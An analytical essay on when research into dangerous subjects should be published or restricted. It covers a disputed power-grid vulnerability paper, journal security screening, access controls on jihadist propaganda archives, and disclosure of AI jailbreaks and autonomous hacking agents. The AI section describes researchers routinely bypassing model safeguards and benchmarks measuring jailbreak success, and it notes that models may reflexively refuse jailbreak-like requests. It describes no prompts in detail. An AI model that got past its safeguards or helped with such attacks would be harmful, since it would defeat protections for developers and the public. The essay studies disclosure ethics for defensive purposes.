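In March 2010 Larry Wortzel, a military strategist and China specialist, told a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese researchers had published a way to make the entire American power grid fail by attacking a small part of it. The paper, by Wang Jianwei and his professor, had appeared in the journal *Safety Science* in 2009. Benton's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US* summarises the *New York Times* report on what followed. Wang, a graduate student in engineering, was surprised that Congress had been told he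 was a potential cyberwarrior. He said he had been looking for weaknesses in order to make grids more stable.

IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher details vulnerability of West Coast power grid* reported that Wang had used public information and that DHS was looking at the paper. The word "attack" in the paper's title probably made things worse. Engineers use it for any simulation that deliberately removes part of a network. American scientists told the *Times*, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, that the paper was a conventional technical exercise and that nobody could use it to take down a grid.

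The paper's main claim also appears to have been wrong. Wang used a simplified model in which the load from a failed point in the network passes to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, electricity redistributes itself across all the available paths, and much of it may go elsewhere. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern American grid using a more realistic model. Removing ten points of the kind that Wang considered surprisingly dangerous caused an average blackout of 5%, compared with 20% when ten points were removed at random. They measured the load at each point differently from Wang, so this was not an exact repeat of his test, but the result is strong evidence against his claim.

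Hines and colleagues worried more that simplified models would lead defenders to protect the wrong equipment than that the models would help an attacker. Their data came from a federal regulator that releases sensitive information on request. The version they analysed had no real locations, so they could test the claim without publishing a map of targets. But their correction showed which kinds of failure caused the largest blackouts, so it was probably more useful to an attacker than the mistaken paper that had alarmed Congress.

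### How often journals hold anything back

The milk paper was unusual even for journals that screened submissions. Campbell reported that *PNAS* had handled more than a hundred papers involving the most dangerous class of biological agents without delaying or changing any of them on security grounds. *Nature* and its sister journals had sent several papers to security advisers, but the advice had not changed any decisions.

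Later figures were similar. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, found that the Nature group had identified 28 papers with potential for misuse among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason. The American Society for Microbiology had sent only three of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal civilian review since 2003, including that of the bird flu papers, had ended by concluding that the research's risks outweighed its benefits.

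Reviewers may have flagged few papers because very little research is dangerous enough to restrict. Most papers add a small step to published work, so an editor can seldom show that a particular paper gives an attacker something new. Many experiments also require skills and equipment that few groups have. But Rappert found it remarkable that reviewers flagged so little, given that the United States had spent billions of dollars on biodefence since 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to raise concern.

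Weak review could produce the same numbers. Rappert noted that scientists lacked security expertise and had no agreed method for comparing an uncertain future attack with an uncertain future benefit. Reviewers also tended to assume that research was beneficial and to demand proof that it was dangerous. Many journals were not looking for dual-use research at all. In the journal survey that Holtcamp describes, only 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years, and one editor had handled such papers without having heard the term. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check after the milk dispute that the 2003 statement was not sufficient and that journals needed "real guidelines".

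The counts of rejected papers also leave out papers that authors changed before or during review. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to alter their research or how they communicated it. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer. In 2013, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin consulted federal agencies and withheld its genetic sequence until an antitoxin was available. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors had persuaded authors to remove or modify details "on several occasions".

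The milk paper is some evidence that review was weak. It went through the special security procedure at *PNAS*, yet the journal's editors said they learned about the improved pasteurisation only when they met officials. Reviewers who don't know which defences exist can't easily judge how much a paper would help an attacker. This is only one paper, and most of the figures come from biology, so they are weak evidence about journals that publish work on power grids or terrorist tactics. A better test would be to give people with security experience a random sample of published papers and ask how many they would have changed.

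## Should terrorist propaganda be reproduced, quoted or restricted?

The milk paper's editors could decide whether to print its details, but militants have already published their propaganda, so a scholar can only decide whether to keep a copy, whom to show it to and how much of it to repeat. Terrorism researchers argued about this most openly over Jihadology, the archive that Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy founded. Until April 2019, anyone could open its contents, which by then included more than 13,000 entries and about 750 gigabytes of video.

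### Why researchers wanted an open archive

Militants' videos often vanish from the internet soon after release. Seamus Hughes, then at George Washington University, told The World (*British Parliament wants to shut down extremist content online*, 2018) that a police source had once described a video in which an American beheaded soldiers. The video was gone from where it was first posted, but Hughes found it on Jihadology and identified the man as Zulfi Hoxha, the son of a New Jersey pizza-shop owner. Tabitha Mwangi, a counterterrorism researcher in Nairobi, used the site mainly to follow al-Shabaab, the group that has affected Kenya most. She said the information was very hard to get "unless you know where to look".

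Terrorist propaganda became harder to find during the 2010s. Winter (2019) recalls in *Researching Jihadist Propaganda* that in summer 2015 he built an archive of Islamic State material by spending three hours a day on about three dozen Twitter hashtags. The group then moved to the messaging app Telegram, which at first made his work easier because one channel carried everything. From 2016 the channels became private, and by 2019 a newcomer usually needed help from someone already inside.

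Winter worried most about what he calls the "gatekeeper effect". If only a few people can see the material, they decide which parts of it matter, and journalists and officials have to take their word for it. Comparing his results with other people's, including one account that contradicted his own, had made him explain his methods better. An open archive lets strangers do the same checking. Winter accepted that extremists might misuse such archives, and that the barriers frustrating researchers also frustrated would-be extremists.

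### The case against open access

In its November 2018 report on the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, the British parliament's intelligence and security committee said that almost all attack planners between 2012 and 2017 had downloaded, shared or consumed extremist media. This does not show that the media caused the plots, since people already planning an attack may seek out such material, and many others watch it without acting on it. But it explains why officials wanted the material to be harder to access. Zelin told the *Financial Times* that the British government had asked him several times in two years to shut his site down. According to The World, officials had asked some websites, including his, to remove content or put it behind a password.

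The government considered it "reckless to publish terrorist propaganda online without safeguards" for people vulnerable to radicalisation. Some researchers agreed. The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), a monitoring organisation in Washington, had always kept its collection closed. Its deputy director, Elliot Zweig, said that researchers' first ethical responsibility was to avoid causing further harm.

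British officials had said that extremists "could" use Jihadology. *How Jihadist Groups exploit Western researchers to promote their theology*, from the research blog Online Jihad, supplied evidence that they did. The blog had followed pro-Islamic State channels on Telegram, where supporters shared links to individual Jihadology videos. On one day in October, it counted 70 different video links, shared 1,125 times in total. A separate page gave access to more than 100 issues of the Islamic State's weekly newspaper, all stored in Zelin's file space. One user explained that he preferred Jihadology links because the site was for studying jihadists and so nobody deleted its content.

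This charge is more serious than careless publicity, because technology companies were removing the group's videos wherever they found them, while a scholar's archive gave supporters a copy that stayed online. The copied links also opened the video without the academic context that was supposed to justify hosting it. Online Jihad also objected that the treatment of people who shared such material was unfair. A British court had jailed Abdul Hamid, a man with serious mental health problems, for two years for posting an Islamic State video on Facebook, while academics praised Zelin for making the same video available to everyone.

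Hughes thought officials misunderstood how people become extremists. He watched hours of Islamic State propaganda every week without becoming a supporter, and argued that radicalisation depended on conversations with recruiters. But he watched as an analyst, while the people who opened a Jihadology link in a pro-Islamic State channel were already among recruiters and sympathisers. If his argument is correct, it gives more reason to worry about links copied into those channels.

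The two sides also disagreed about who needed the archive. Online Jihad called it a "crutch" and argued that anyone qualified to interpret jihadist material should be able to find it. That may be true of specialists who read Arabic and monitor Telegram daily, but it is a poor standard for a historian, a prosecutor or a student who wants to check a specialist's work. Letting such readers check that work is the remedy for the gatekeeping Winter described.

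It is harder to establish how much Jihadology mattered to militants. In *The Case of Jihadology and the Securitization of Academia*, Zelin (2021) replied that three studies, covering Telegram and Twitter and both Arabic and English, suggested the concern was "more conjecture than based on empirical data". The Program on Extremism's *Encrypted Extremism* (2019), which covered 636 English-language pro-Islamic State channels and groups between June 2017 and October 2018, gives some idea of the sites Jihadology competed with. According to Gizmodo, the outside websites these channels and groups linked to most included Google, Twitter, YouTube and above all Archive.org, a general internet library.

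Zelin and his critics could both be right, because they were counting different things. Online Jihad showed that supporters regularly used Jihadology, mostly in Arabic channels, but not what share of all their links led there. The figure of 1,125 shares also doesn't measure how many people watched. The blog did report clicks in one case, where two Jihadology links on a page built by supporters had attracted about 350 and 240. "Conjecture" is too dismissive a word for this evidence, but the figures don't suggest that the Islamic State depended on Zelin.

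### The redesign of April 2019

On 10 April 2019 Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based initiative launched by a United Nations counterterrorism body, announced a new version of Jihadology. *Launching an updated version of Jihadology* (2019) describes twelve months of work, so the project began well before the dispute reached the newspapers in December 2018. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Twitter, Microsoft, Facebook and YouTube had founded, paid for the work. These companies therefore helped to fund an archive of jihadist videos while they were under the most pressure to delete such videos from their own platforms.

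According to Jihadology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Zelin can now place an entry behind a login if it is particularly sensitive, for instance because it contains or incites violence. Visitors without an account see only the title and date of a protected entry. The site's analysis stays open to everyone.

People can register automatically with an email address from an approved domain. These domains include American universities (.edu), the US government and military (.gov and .mil), their equivalents in other countries, such as British universities (.ac.uk), and some individual organisations, such as the United Nations. Everyone else has to apply and give a reason, at first by email to Zelin and now, according to Jihadology's *Register*, through a form on the site. Logged-in users still see a warning before sensitive material. Tech Against Terrorism said that Jihadology would run the system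 alone and share no registration data with governments, GIFCT or Tech Against Terrorism itself.

Online Jihad had documented supporters taking original web addresses from the site and sharing them. A password on the page alone would have left the videos accessible, so Tech Against Terrorism also hid those addresses from visitors without accounts and built a video player that works only behind the login.

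Jihadology's registration system checks affiliation more than intent. The site says that only people with a "clearly demonstrated legitimate research interest" can register, but an automatic check of an email address shows only an affiliation. Any student with a university account can get in, whatever they study. One passage of the site's explanation also lists .org among the recognised endings, and anybody can buy a .org address. That passage may just be loosely worded, since the fuller list mentions only un.org.

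Showing titles to everyone is a sensible compromise, since a scholar can learn that a document exists before applying to read it. However, people can also use a title to search for the material elsewhere. Online Jihad tested this in May 2017 by typing the English title of an Islamic State video into Google, as a curious beginner might. Ten of the first fifteen results led to the video.

### The Norwegian repository

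The field had already used controlled access. In 2016 FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, opened the Jihadi Document Repository with the University of Oslo. FFI researchers had been collecting jihadist documents since 1999, mostly from websites that no longer exist, and they included only those they judged authentic. Applicants email FFI their full name, institution and research interests, and FFI gives those it approves a password for the whole collection.

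| | Jihadology since April 2019 | Jihadi Document Repository | MEMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | The most sensitive entries | The whole collection | The whole collection |
| Usual way in | An approved email address | An email that FFI staff assess | A request to MEMRI |
| People without an institution | May apply and give a reason | No separate route described | No separate route described |
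| Price | Free, except for translations | Free | Sometimes a fee |

FFI asks the more useful question, because an applicant's research interests are some evidence of their purpose. But its method requires a person to read every application, which is manageable for a specialist collection of documents but would burden one scholar running a site as large as Jihadology. Automatic approval gives Zelin more time to consider the unusual cases.

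The repository was also closed from the start, so nobody lost access. Jihadology's readers were used to an open site, and some had no institution to vouch for them. Zelin (2023), *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale*, makes a broader objection on behalf of such people, arguing that treating research as a security matter favours those with secure posts, and Western researchers over those in poorer countries. Zelin doubts that anyone could start something like Jihadology today. An approved list will leave out people like an unemployed graduate who reads Arabic and has a good idea for an archive.

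### What changed after 2019

No published study has counted how often militants shared Jihadology links before and after the redesign, although this would not have been difficult, since the blog Online Jihad had already shown how. *Documents in Caliphate Library*, a 2019 analysis on the blog, came closest. It examined a list of more than 500 links that supporters advertised as impossible to delete. The links led most often to the video service that Jihadology used. But the analysis does not establish whether supporters compiled the list before or after the April redesign, so it cannot show whether the login worked.

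Pieter Van Ostaeyen, a Belgian analyst, put his blog on jihadists behind a password after a request that he was told came from Indian intelligence. In a BuzzFeed News report that the Middle East Forum republished as *Now Academics Studying ISIS Are Feeling the Heat of An Internet Crackdown*, he said traffic had fallen from 546,000 visitors in 2015 to 1,232 in 2017. The password can't explain the whole drop, because public interest in the Islamic State was near its height in 2015 and Van Ostaeyen had almost stopped posting. Still, it is unlikely that most of the half a million lost visitors were militants. Jihadist accounts on Telegram kept mentioning the blog after he locked it.

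Propaganda as a whole remained easy to find. Between December 2020 and February 2021, an investigation for GNET, an academic network on extremism and technology, found 130 web addresses directly linked to the Islamic State, including 28 standalone websites and blogs and 74 file-sharing services. In 2022 another GNET article still described access to militant Islamist propaganda as quick and easy. ISD's *A decade after the caliphate* found that Islamic State supporters had kept up their online presence despite years of removals. The redesign may well have stopped an academic site from serving as a host, but it can't have made much difference to a determined searcher.

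The evidence that research suffered is no better. Zelin surveyed people in the field in December 2022 and received 44 genuine answers, after discarding seven from extremists trying to spoil the results. About 57% had lost an account or stored content to a technology company's takedown. Those losses harmed researchers, but the login on Jihadology did not cause them. Zelin also advertised the survey through Jihadology and his own Twitter account, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

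The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentage. Michael Loadenthal, who runs a project tracking American prosecutions for political violence, told Zelin that Google had deleted the project's files, which set his team back five months and led some members to quit. WhatsApp banned Zelin four times in 2021. When he returned after the third ban, 24 of the jihadist accounts he had been following were still active. Telegram handled the problem better after a mass removal in 2019 also removed dozens of researchers. Zelin wrote from his institutional address with proof of identity and got his account back in six hours. The company then kept a list of approved researchers, which again works best for researchers affiliated with an institution.

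Whittaker and Craanen (2025) accept that removing terrorist content can be effective, but argue that it can also harm the public by pushing supporters into closed groups where everyone agrees with them. This concern applies more to deleting militants' accounts than to restricting access to an archive, because requiring a login on Jihadology doesn't move anyone's conversation elsewhere.

Jihadology could settle part of the argument by publishing how many people apply for access each year, how many it refuses and how many have no institutional affiliation. Those figures would show whether it is excluding independent scholars, without identifying anyone.

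### Screenshots and links

People have to seek out an archive, whereas a post on social media puts propaganda in front of people who weren't looking for it. The blog Online Jihad studied how researchers spread propaganda this way, a problem Conway had raised, by following tweets about *Rumiyah*, an Islamic State magazine. It found one cluster of accounts that lasted from issue to issue, which was unexpected because Twitter kept suspending the group's supporters. The cluster was made up of academics, commentators, reporters and companies that sell monitoring services, and they were posting Islamic State's own banners and extracts from the magazine.

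When the Islamic State claimed the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, researchers tweeted the claim itself, and four of those tweets received about 100 retweets in total. An account that analysed public information also posted a clip from an Islamic State video, and the clip was viewed 35,600 times. A user whose name referred to the Islamic State later linked to that post, apparently because Twitter was reluctant to delete an analyst's posts.

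Online Jihad concludes that researchers probably gave the group a larger audience than it could have reached alone. That is plausible for a suspended group with few accounts left, but the retweet data cannot confirm it because they don't show who saw the posts, and a specialist's followers may mostly be other specialists.

Sharing propaganda can also protect people. In 2018 Joshua Landis, an expert on Syria at the University of Oklahoma, linked on his blog to an Islamic State statement that named Syria's Druze minority as a target. Twitter blocked every link to the blog in response, then relented after protests and called the block a mistake. Anyone trying to protect the Druze needed to know what the threat was and that it was genuine, which a scholar could usually convey with a summary and a short translated quotation.

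Researchers have begun to withhold propaganda for less considered reasons. Riccardo Valle, who studies jihadism in Afghanistan and Pakistan, told Zelin that he no longer posted any extremist images, even with the logos covered, because he was afraid of losing his account. His caution may well limit the spread of propaganda, but it is a response to a company's unpredictable enforcement. A norm should let him work out in advance which images he can justify posting.

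### The Christchurch manifesto

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He broadcast the attack live on Facebook and circulated a manifesto. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. Eight days after the attack the country's chief censor, David Shanks, classified the manifesto as objectionable, which made possessing or distributing it a crime. Journalists and researchers could apply to his office for an exemption.

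A New Zealand scholar therefore has to ask permission before reading, whereas a British scholar may read first and rely on the research defence if charged. Asking first gives more certainty, but it could delay urgent work in the days after an attack. It also means that the state decides who gets access, rather than a fellow researcher, as at Jihadology.

New Zealand's ban did not apply abroad, where the Christchurch attacker's imitators were. Within five months, gunmen had attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, and a shop in El Paso, Texas, after praising him in texts of their own. In May 2022 another gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He said that a short clip on an anonymous message board had led him to the full Christchurch video and the manifesto, parts of which he copied into his own.

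These attackers said whom they were imitating, which is some of the best evidence that a manifesto can encourage imitation. Their statements, like al-Zawahiri's message about biological weapons, show where an idea came from. They don't show whether the attackers would have acted anyway, and the Buffalo gunman found the material on a message board, not in a scholar's article. But researchers can't assume that an extract is harmless because it is brief, since a clip of a few seconds led him to look for the rest.

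Investigators needed the Buffalo manifesto too. Hughes told Zelin that a US prosecutor had asked him for a copy and that Google Drive had blocked him from sharing it. He said a researcher had to save such a document within about ten minutes or never get it. A controlled archive that accepted new material quickly would have given the prosecutor a copy without leaving the text publicly available.

### Does coverage lead to more attacks?

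Researchers can run experiments to measure whether a chatbot changes volunteers' opinions, but giving volunteers manifestos to see whether they imitate the violence would be as unethical as running a similar trial with weapons manuals. Researchers who study imitation therefore look for patterns in real violence.

In 2015, Sherry Towers and colleagues published one of the best-known studies of whether mass killings prompt others, in the journal PLOS ONE. They used the dates of American mass killings with firearms from 2006 to 2013 and of school shootings from 1997 to 2013. A model in which each incident temporarily raised the chance of another fitted these dates better than one in which incidents had no influence on each other. A mass killing seemed to raise the risk for an average of 13 days and to prompt at least 0.30 further mass killings. For school shootings the figure was 0.22. The team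 found no such effect for shootings with fewer deaths, and suggested that these received too little national coverage to inspire anyone.

That last comparison is the only evidence linking the effect to the media, since the team did not measure coverage. Incidents can also cluster by chance or because something else, such as the school calendar, affects them all. In 2018 Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek used a different method to re-examine the mass killings from the same years and found no evidence of contagion. The effect is therefore uncertain even for the events where it should be easiest to detect.

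In a 2019 article in the European Economic Review, the economist Michael Jetter compared the time that American television news gave to al-Qaeda after September 2001 with the number of attacks the group then carried out. A group that is about to attack may already be in the news, so a correlation alone would not show that coverage leads to attacks. Jetter therefore used natural disasters, which push other stories off the air for reasons unrelated to al-Qaeda. If attacks become rarer after a disaster displaces coverage of the group, the coverage probably contributed to the attacks. He estimated that one extra minute in a half-hour programme led to about one more attack in the following week, with an average of 4.9 casualties.

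The design works only if disasters affect al-Qaeda's attacks solely through the news. A week is also very short for planning an attack, so publicity may have persuaded the group to bring forward operations it would have carried out later. In that case, the total number of attacks rose by less than the estimate implies. Jetter also counted all coverage of al-Qaeda, including reporting that reproduced none of its propaganda.

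Neither study tested anything like a quotation in an academic journal, which reaches far fewer people and usually appears months or years after an attack. The studies are more relevant to a researcher who posts the attacker's own images within an hour of the attack, when the audience is largest and the post works much like a news report. A scholar can then confirm that a manifesto exists and describe its ideology without posting its title, its images or a link.

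Later scholarly work needs to quote the exact words, because readers can't judge an interpretation of a text they haven't seen. A translated sentence or two with commentary is usually enough, and the reference can point to a controlled archive. The Norwegian repository asks its users to cite a document by author, title, date and collection, which lets other researchers register and find the original without giving casual readers a link. This works only if the archive accepts registrations from people without a university address. Otherwise they have to trust the quotation or look for the original on a militant channel.

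## How do AI researchers decide what to publish about jailbreaks and attack tools?

Unlike a scholar who quotes a manifesto its author has already published, a computer scientist who releases an AI hacking tool gives readers something new, which they can use against a target of their choosing. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025; revised 2026) examines how the builders of such tools address that risk in their publications.

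### An audit of 54 hacking agents

One review covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each of which introduces an autonomous hacking agent, software that uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps of an attack on a computer system. These agents are usually meant for penetration testing, in which someone breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The team searched the publication database Scopus and found 215 papers, of which 35 qualified. Because much of this work appears only as preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, the team also screened 186 papers that cited two influential early studies and added 19. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and company threat reports.

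Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentions dual use and whether the authors released their code. The points came from the conference rules for 2026 and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computer research. Two AI models also scored the papers, and Happe and his co-author reviewed every disagreement.

| What the paper reports | Papers | Share of the 54 |
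|---|---|---|
| Protection for the researchers' own test environment | 49 | 91% |
| The tool's dual-use potential | 31 | 57% |
| Release of the code, or offensive prompts printed in the paper | 27 | 50% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Telling the model's provider about a bypass | 0 | 0% |

A concrete measure could be reporting a vulnerability, restricting access to the tool, or advising defenders specifically on how to deal with AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, the share rises to about a third. Even by that broader count, 15 of the 31 papers that recognised dual use included no such measure. Most of the precautions applied to the experiment itself. For example, an isolated test network keeps an agent out of a hospital's computers during the research, but it doesn't prevent misuse by someone who downloads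 the agent afterwards.

None of the nine papers that reported a safeguard bypass mentioned telling the company whose model it was, though three other papers described contacting a company about dangerous capabilities. The bypasses go back to the two early studies. Happe and Cito, who wrote one of those studies, suggest that researchers now see a bypass as a routine step in getting an agent to run rather than a finding to report.

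The audit records only what authors wrote down. Some may have emailed a company without mentioning it, and some may have kept their code private for safety without giving a reason. If all 23 papers that did not mention their code had withheld it to prevent misuse, and general advice also counted as a precaution, the number with some precaution would be 38 of 54. The true figure is probably well below this most generous estimate. Release was not simply a sign of ignorance, since 19 of the 27 papers that released code or prompts mentioned dual use, compared with 12 of the other 27.

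### From staged release to conference rules

The AI field's best-known early case of withholding a model was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other researchers had already built a comparable model by then, so the delay gave people time to study the risk but could not stop others from gaining the capability. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers and that conferences consider those harms in peer review.

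Computer security conferences have since made some of this compulsory. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences. All six reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but only two, the USENIX Security Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, always required a separate ethics section. Two others gave authors only a sentence or two of instructions.

USENIX, the association that runs the first of these conferences, asked the most of authors. They had to consider everyone the research or its publication might affect, list the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and explain why they had decided to publish. According to its guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish, and approval from a university ethics committee is not enough because such committees may not understand computer security. FRETS, the framework for terrorism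 research, has no comparable question about publication.

The same conference also required authors to share their code and data when they submitted a paper, or explain why they could not. USENIX said it would reject an accepted paper if the authors withheld this material without a satisfactory reason. Authors could withhold an attack method to keep it from attackers until defences were in place, but release was the default, so researchers who built a hacking agent had to argue for an exception.

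The two conferences' ethics rules have diverged for 2027. USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it still strongly encourages one and reviewers still judge a paper's ethics. It expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, which could be a problem for research on hacking agents, now an established kind itself. One useful rule lets authors show material to reviewers in confidence and keep it from the public because of "adversarial risk". The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy still requires every author to fill in an ethics statement, and a committee examines papers that reviewers flag. Authors must disclose vulnerabilities by the deadline for replying to reviewers, and anyone presenting a new attack tool must discuss how people could use it for harm.

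Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit describes earlier practice and can't show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because an author can satisfy most of them by describing the danger. An agent that repeats known attacks in a sealed laboratory reveals no new vulnerability and involves no human participants, so the rules on disclosure and ethics review may not apply to it. Happe and Cito propose that authors also advise defenders, report bypasses to the model's provider, and consider how better models would change the risk.

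Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that future models could make the tool more dangerous. This is a serious omission, because a hacking agent improves when its user connects it to a better model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites one existing agent whose success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the models that appeared around November 2025. An author who correctly judged a tool too weak to matter could therefore be wrong a year later, even if the tool's code had not changed.

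### The MLCommons disclosure policy

Fifty of the papers in the audit released code or prompts, or did not say what had happened to them. By contrast, Maple and colleagues explain item by item what they published from the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and what they withheld. The benchmark tests eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm, first worded plainly and then as jailbreaks. A group of AI models judges whether each answer is unsafe.

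| Material | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Overall grades for each model, and pooled figures for each type of harm and category of attack | Any one model's figures for a type of harm or category of attack |
| Attacks | The broad categories | The specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code |
| AI judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models and instructions it consists of |

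Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect the restricted records under controlled conditions. So far one member organisation of MLCommons has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks. An outside review would be more convincing, since a Google DeepMind employee co-wrote the paper and Google made two of the eight models.

The team judged the worst realistic outcome of an irreversible release by considering how severe and widespread each type of harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the content had a lawful use. They also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether they mainly lacked information or materials. The last question is useful because a published result matters less when the main difficulty is obtaining a substance, as it was in most of the food and water poisonings that Brainard and Hunter catalogued.

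These questions led to different plans for the two most sensitive subjects. For weapons capable of mass harm, where the need for specialist knowledge is a real barrier, the team expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled figures. The team scrutinised child sexual exploitation just as closely, since such content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts said that results for individual models would help the organisations that respond to this abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future. The experts' advice changed the decision because they could name readers who would use the figures, which most people arguing for openness in this field do not do.

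At a member organisation's suggestion, MLCommons made it a condition that results this sensitive be published only with known margins of error. The current version can't meet that condition. Compared with human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The judge also gives only a yes or no, and 24 requests per type of harm is a small sample. Maple and colleagues therefore withheld the detailed results for individual models on every type of harm.

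The arithmetic supports their caution. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe would give a perfectly safe model an unsafe rate of 37.9%, but the measured rate across all eight models under attack was 18.65%. The judge must therefore have had a lower false-alarm rate in the benchmark than on the human-labelled answers, and nobody knows how its errors differ between models. A detailed ranking might therefore have been wrong and still have steered attackers towards a particular model.

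Pooled results are less useful to defenders, though. A company choosing between the eight models can learn that jailbreaks raised the overall share of unsafe answers about such weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%, but not which models were responsible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes a ranking of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Such a ranking puts pressure on the lowest-ranked developer to improve its model, but developers of open-weight models like those MLCommons tested could improve only the next version.

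### Arguments for openness and restriction

Replication is the main scientific reason to release everything. A jailbreak's measured success depends on the prompts, the model's settings and the judge that scores the responses, so a reader who has none of these can't easily tell a real effect from a quirk of the test. The benchmark JailbreakBench required open release of any attack submitted to it. The later *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) goes further with software that turns published jailbreak papers into working attacks, so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions. *Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges in its impact statement that this may also make the attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. The software also weakens the protection an author gets from withholding code, since a detailed description of the method may now be enough to rebuild the attack.

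Openness can also speed up repairs. Happe and colleagues trace this argument to the old dispute in computer security between full disclosure, in which a researcher publishes a flaw at once to force the owner to act, and coordinated disclosure, which software companies prefer. Controls on information can hamper defenders too. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added software for breaking into computers to its list. The rule hindered researchers who reported flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt it as written, and negotiators later narrowed it.

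Some authors reason that their methods are already public. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withholds the successful prompts because their exact wording could help attackers, though researchers can request them from the author. But the author did not notify the three companies before publication, on the grounds that the general methods were well known and the study had revealed no new technical vulnerability. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because wording that could help attackers would probably also help the companies block them, and a private email would have taken little effort.

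One of the stronger reasons for restricting publication is that the same jailbreak may work on several companies' systems, so one company's repair does not make publication safe. Nobody can repair the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Attackers are also interested in jailbreaking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite a report that the jihadist group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning. The article does not show that the group learned its methods from researchers, or that the training made its attacks more effective. Happe and colleagues mention a more direct case, in which someone used openly available agent software to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance, but they don't say whether that software came from academic research.

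Secrecy also stops developers from training a model to pass the benchmark, or tuning it to score well with a published judge. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These models may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it contained, which would make them seem more robust than they are. Other possible explanations are that the models failed to understand the altered requests or that the judge misclassified the answers. MLCommons's ordinary safety benchmark keeps some of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by using a public set of prompts for practice and a private set for the official score.

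Happe and colleagues find that ethical theories don't settle whether to release an attack tool. The tradition of disclosure favours releasing its code, while an approach that builds values into a tool's design favours limits on who can run it and how. Open code lets users both inspect a tool's safeguards and remove them. Happe and colleagues suggest that review boards should assess the most dangerous tools before publication, and that nobody should openly publish a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself.

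For most jailbreak papers the choice is less stark, because different readers need different amounts of detail. Other scientists need the full prompts to repeat the experiment, and the developer needs them to fix the problem, but an ordinary reader can usually judge the finding from the category of attack and the success rate. Researchers can meet all of these needs by publishing the category and success rate, notifying the developer privately, and giving other scientists controlled access to the prompts, provided that someone at the developer reads the report.

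### Outside testers and their legal risk

Outside researchers can lose their accounts for testing a model, even before they have findings to report. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Researchers also disagreed about whether to notify companies before publication and whether to release prompts, and some shared their findings only with close contacts. These observations came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problems were.

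"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop attackers from passing as researchers, a company could let universities or non-profits approve applicants, or it could review suspensions afterwards. The first method resembles Jihadology's list of approved email domains and would also be hard for capable people without an institution to use. The second is open to them, but only after they have lost access.

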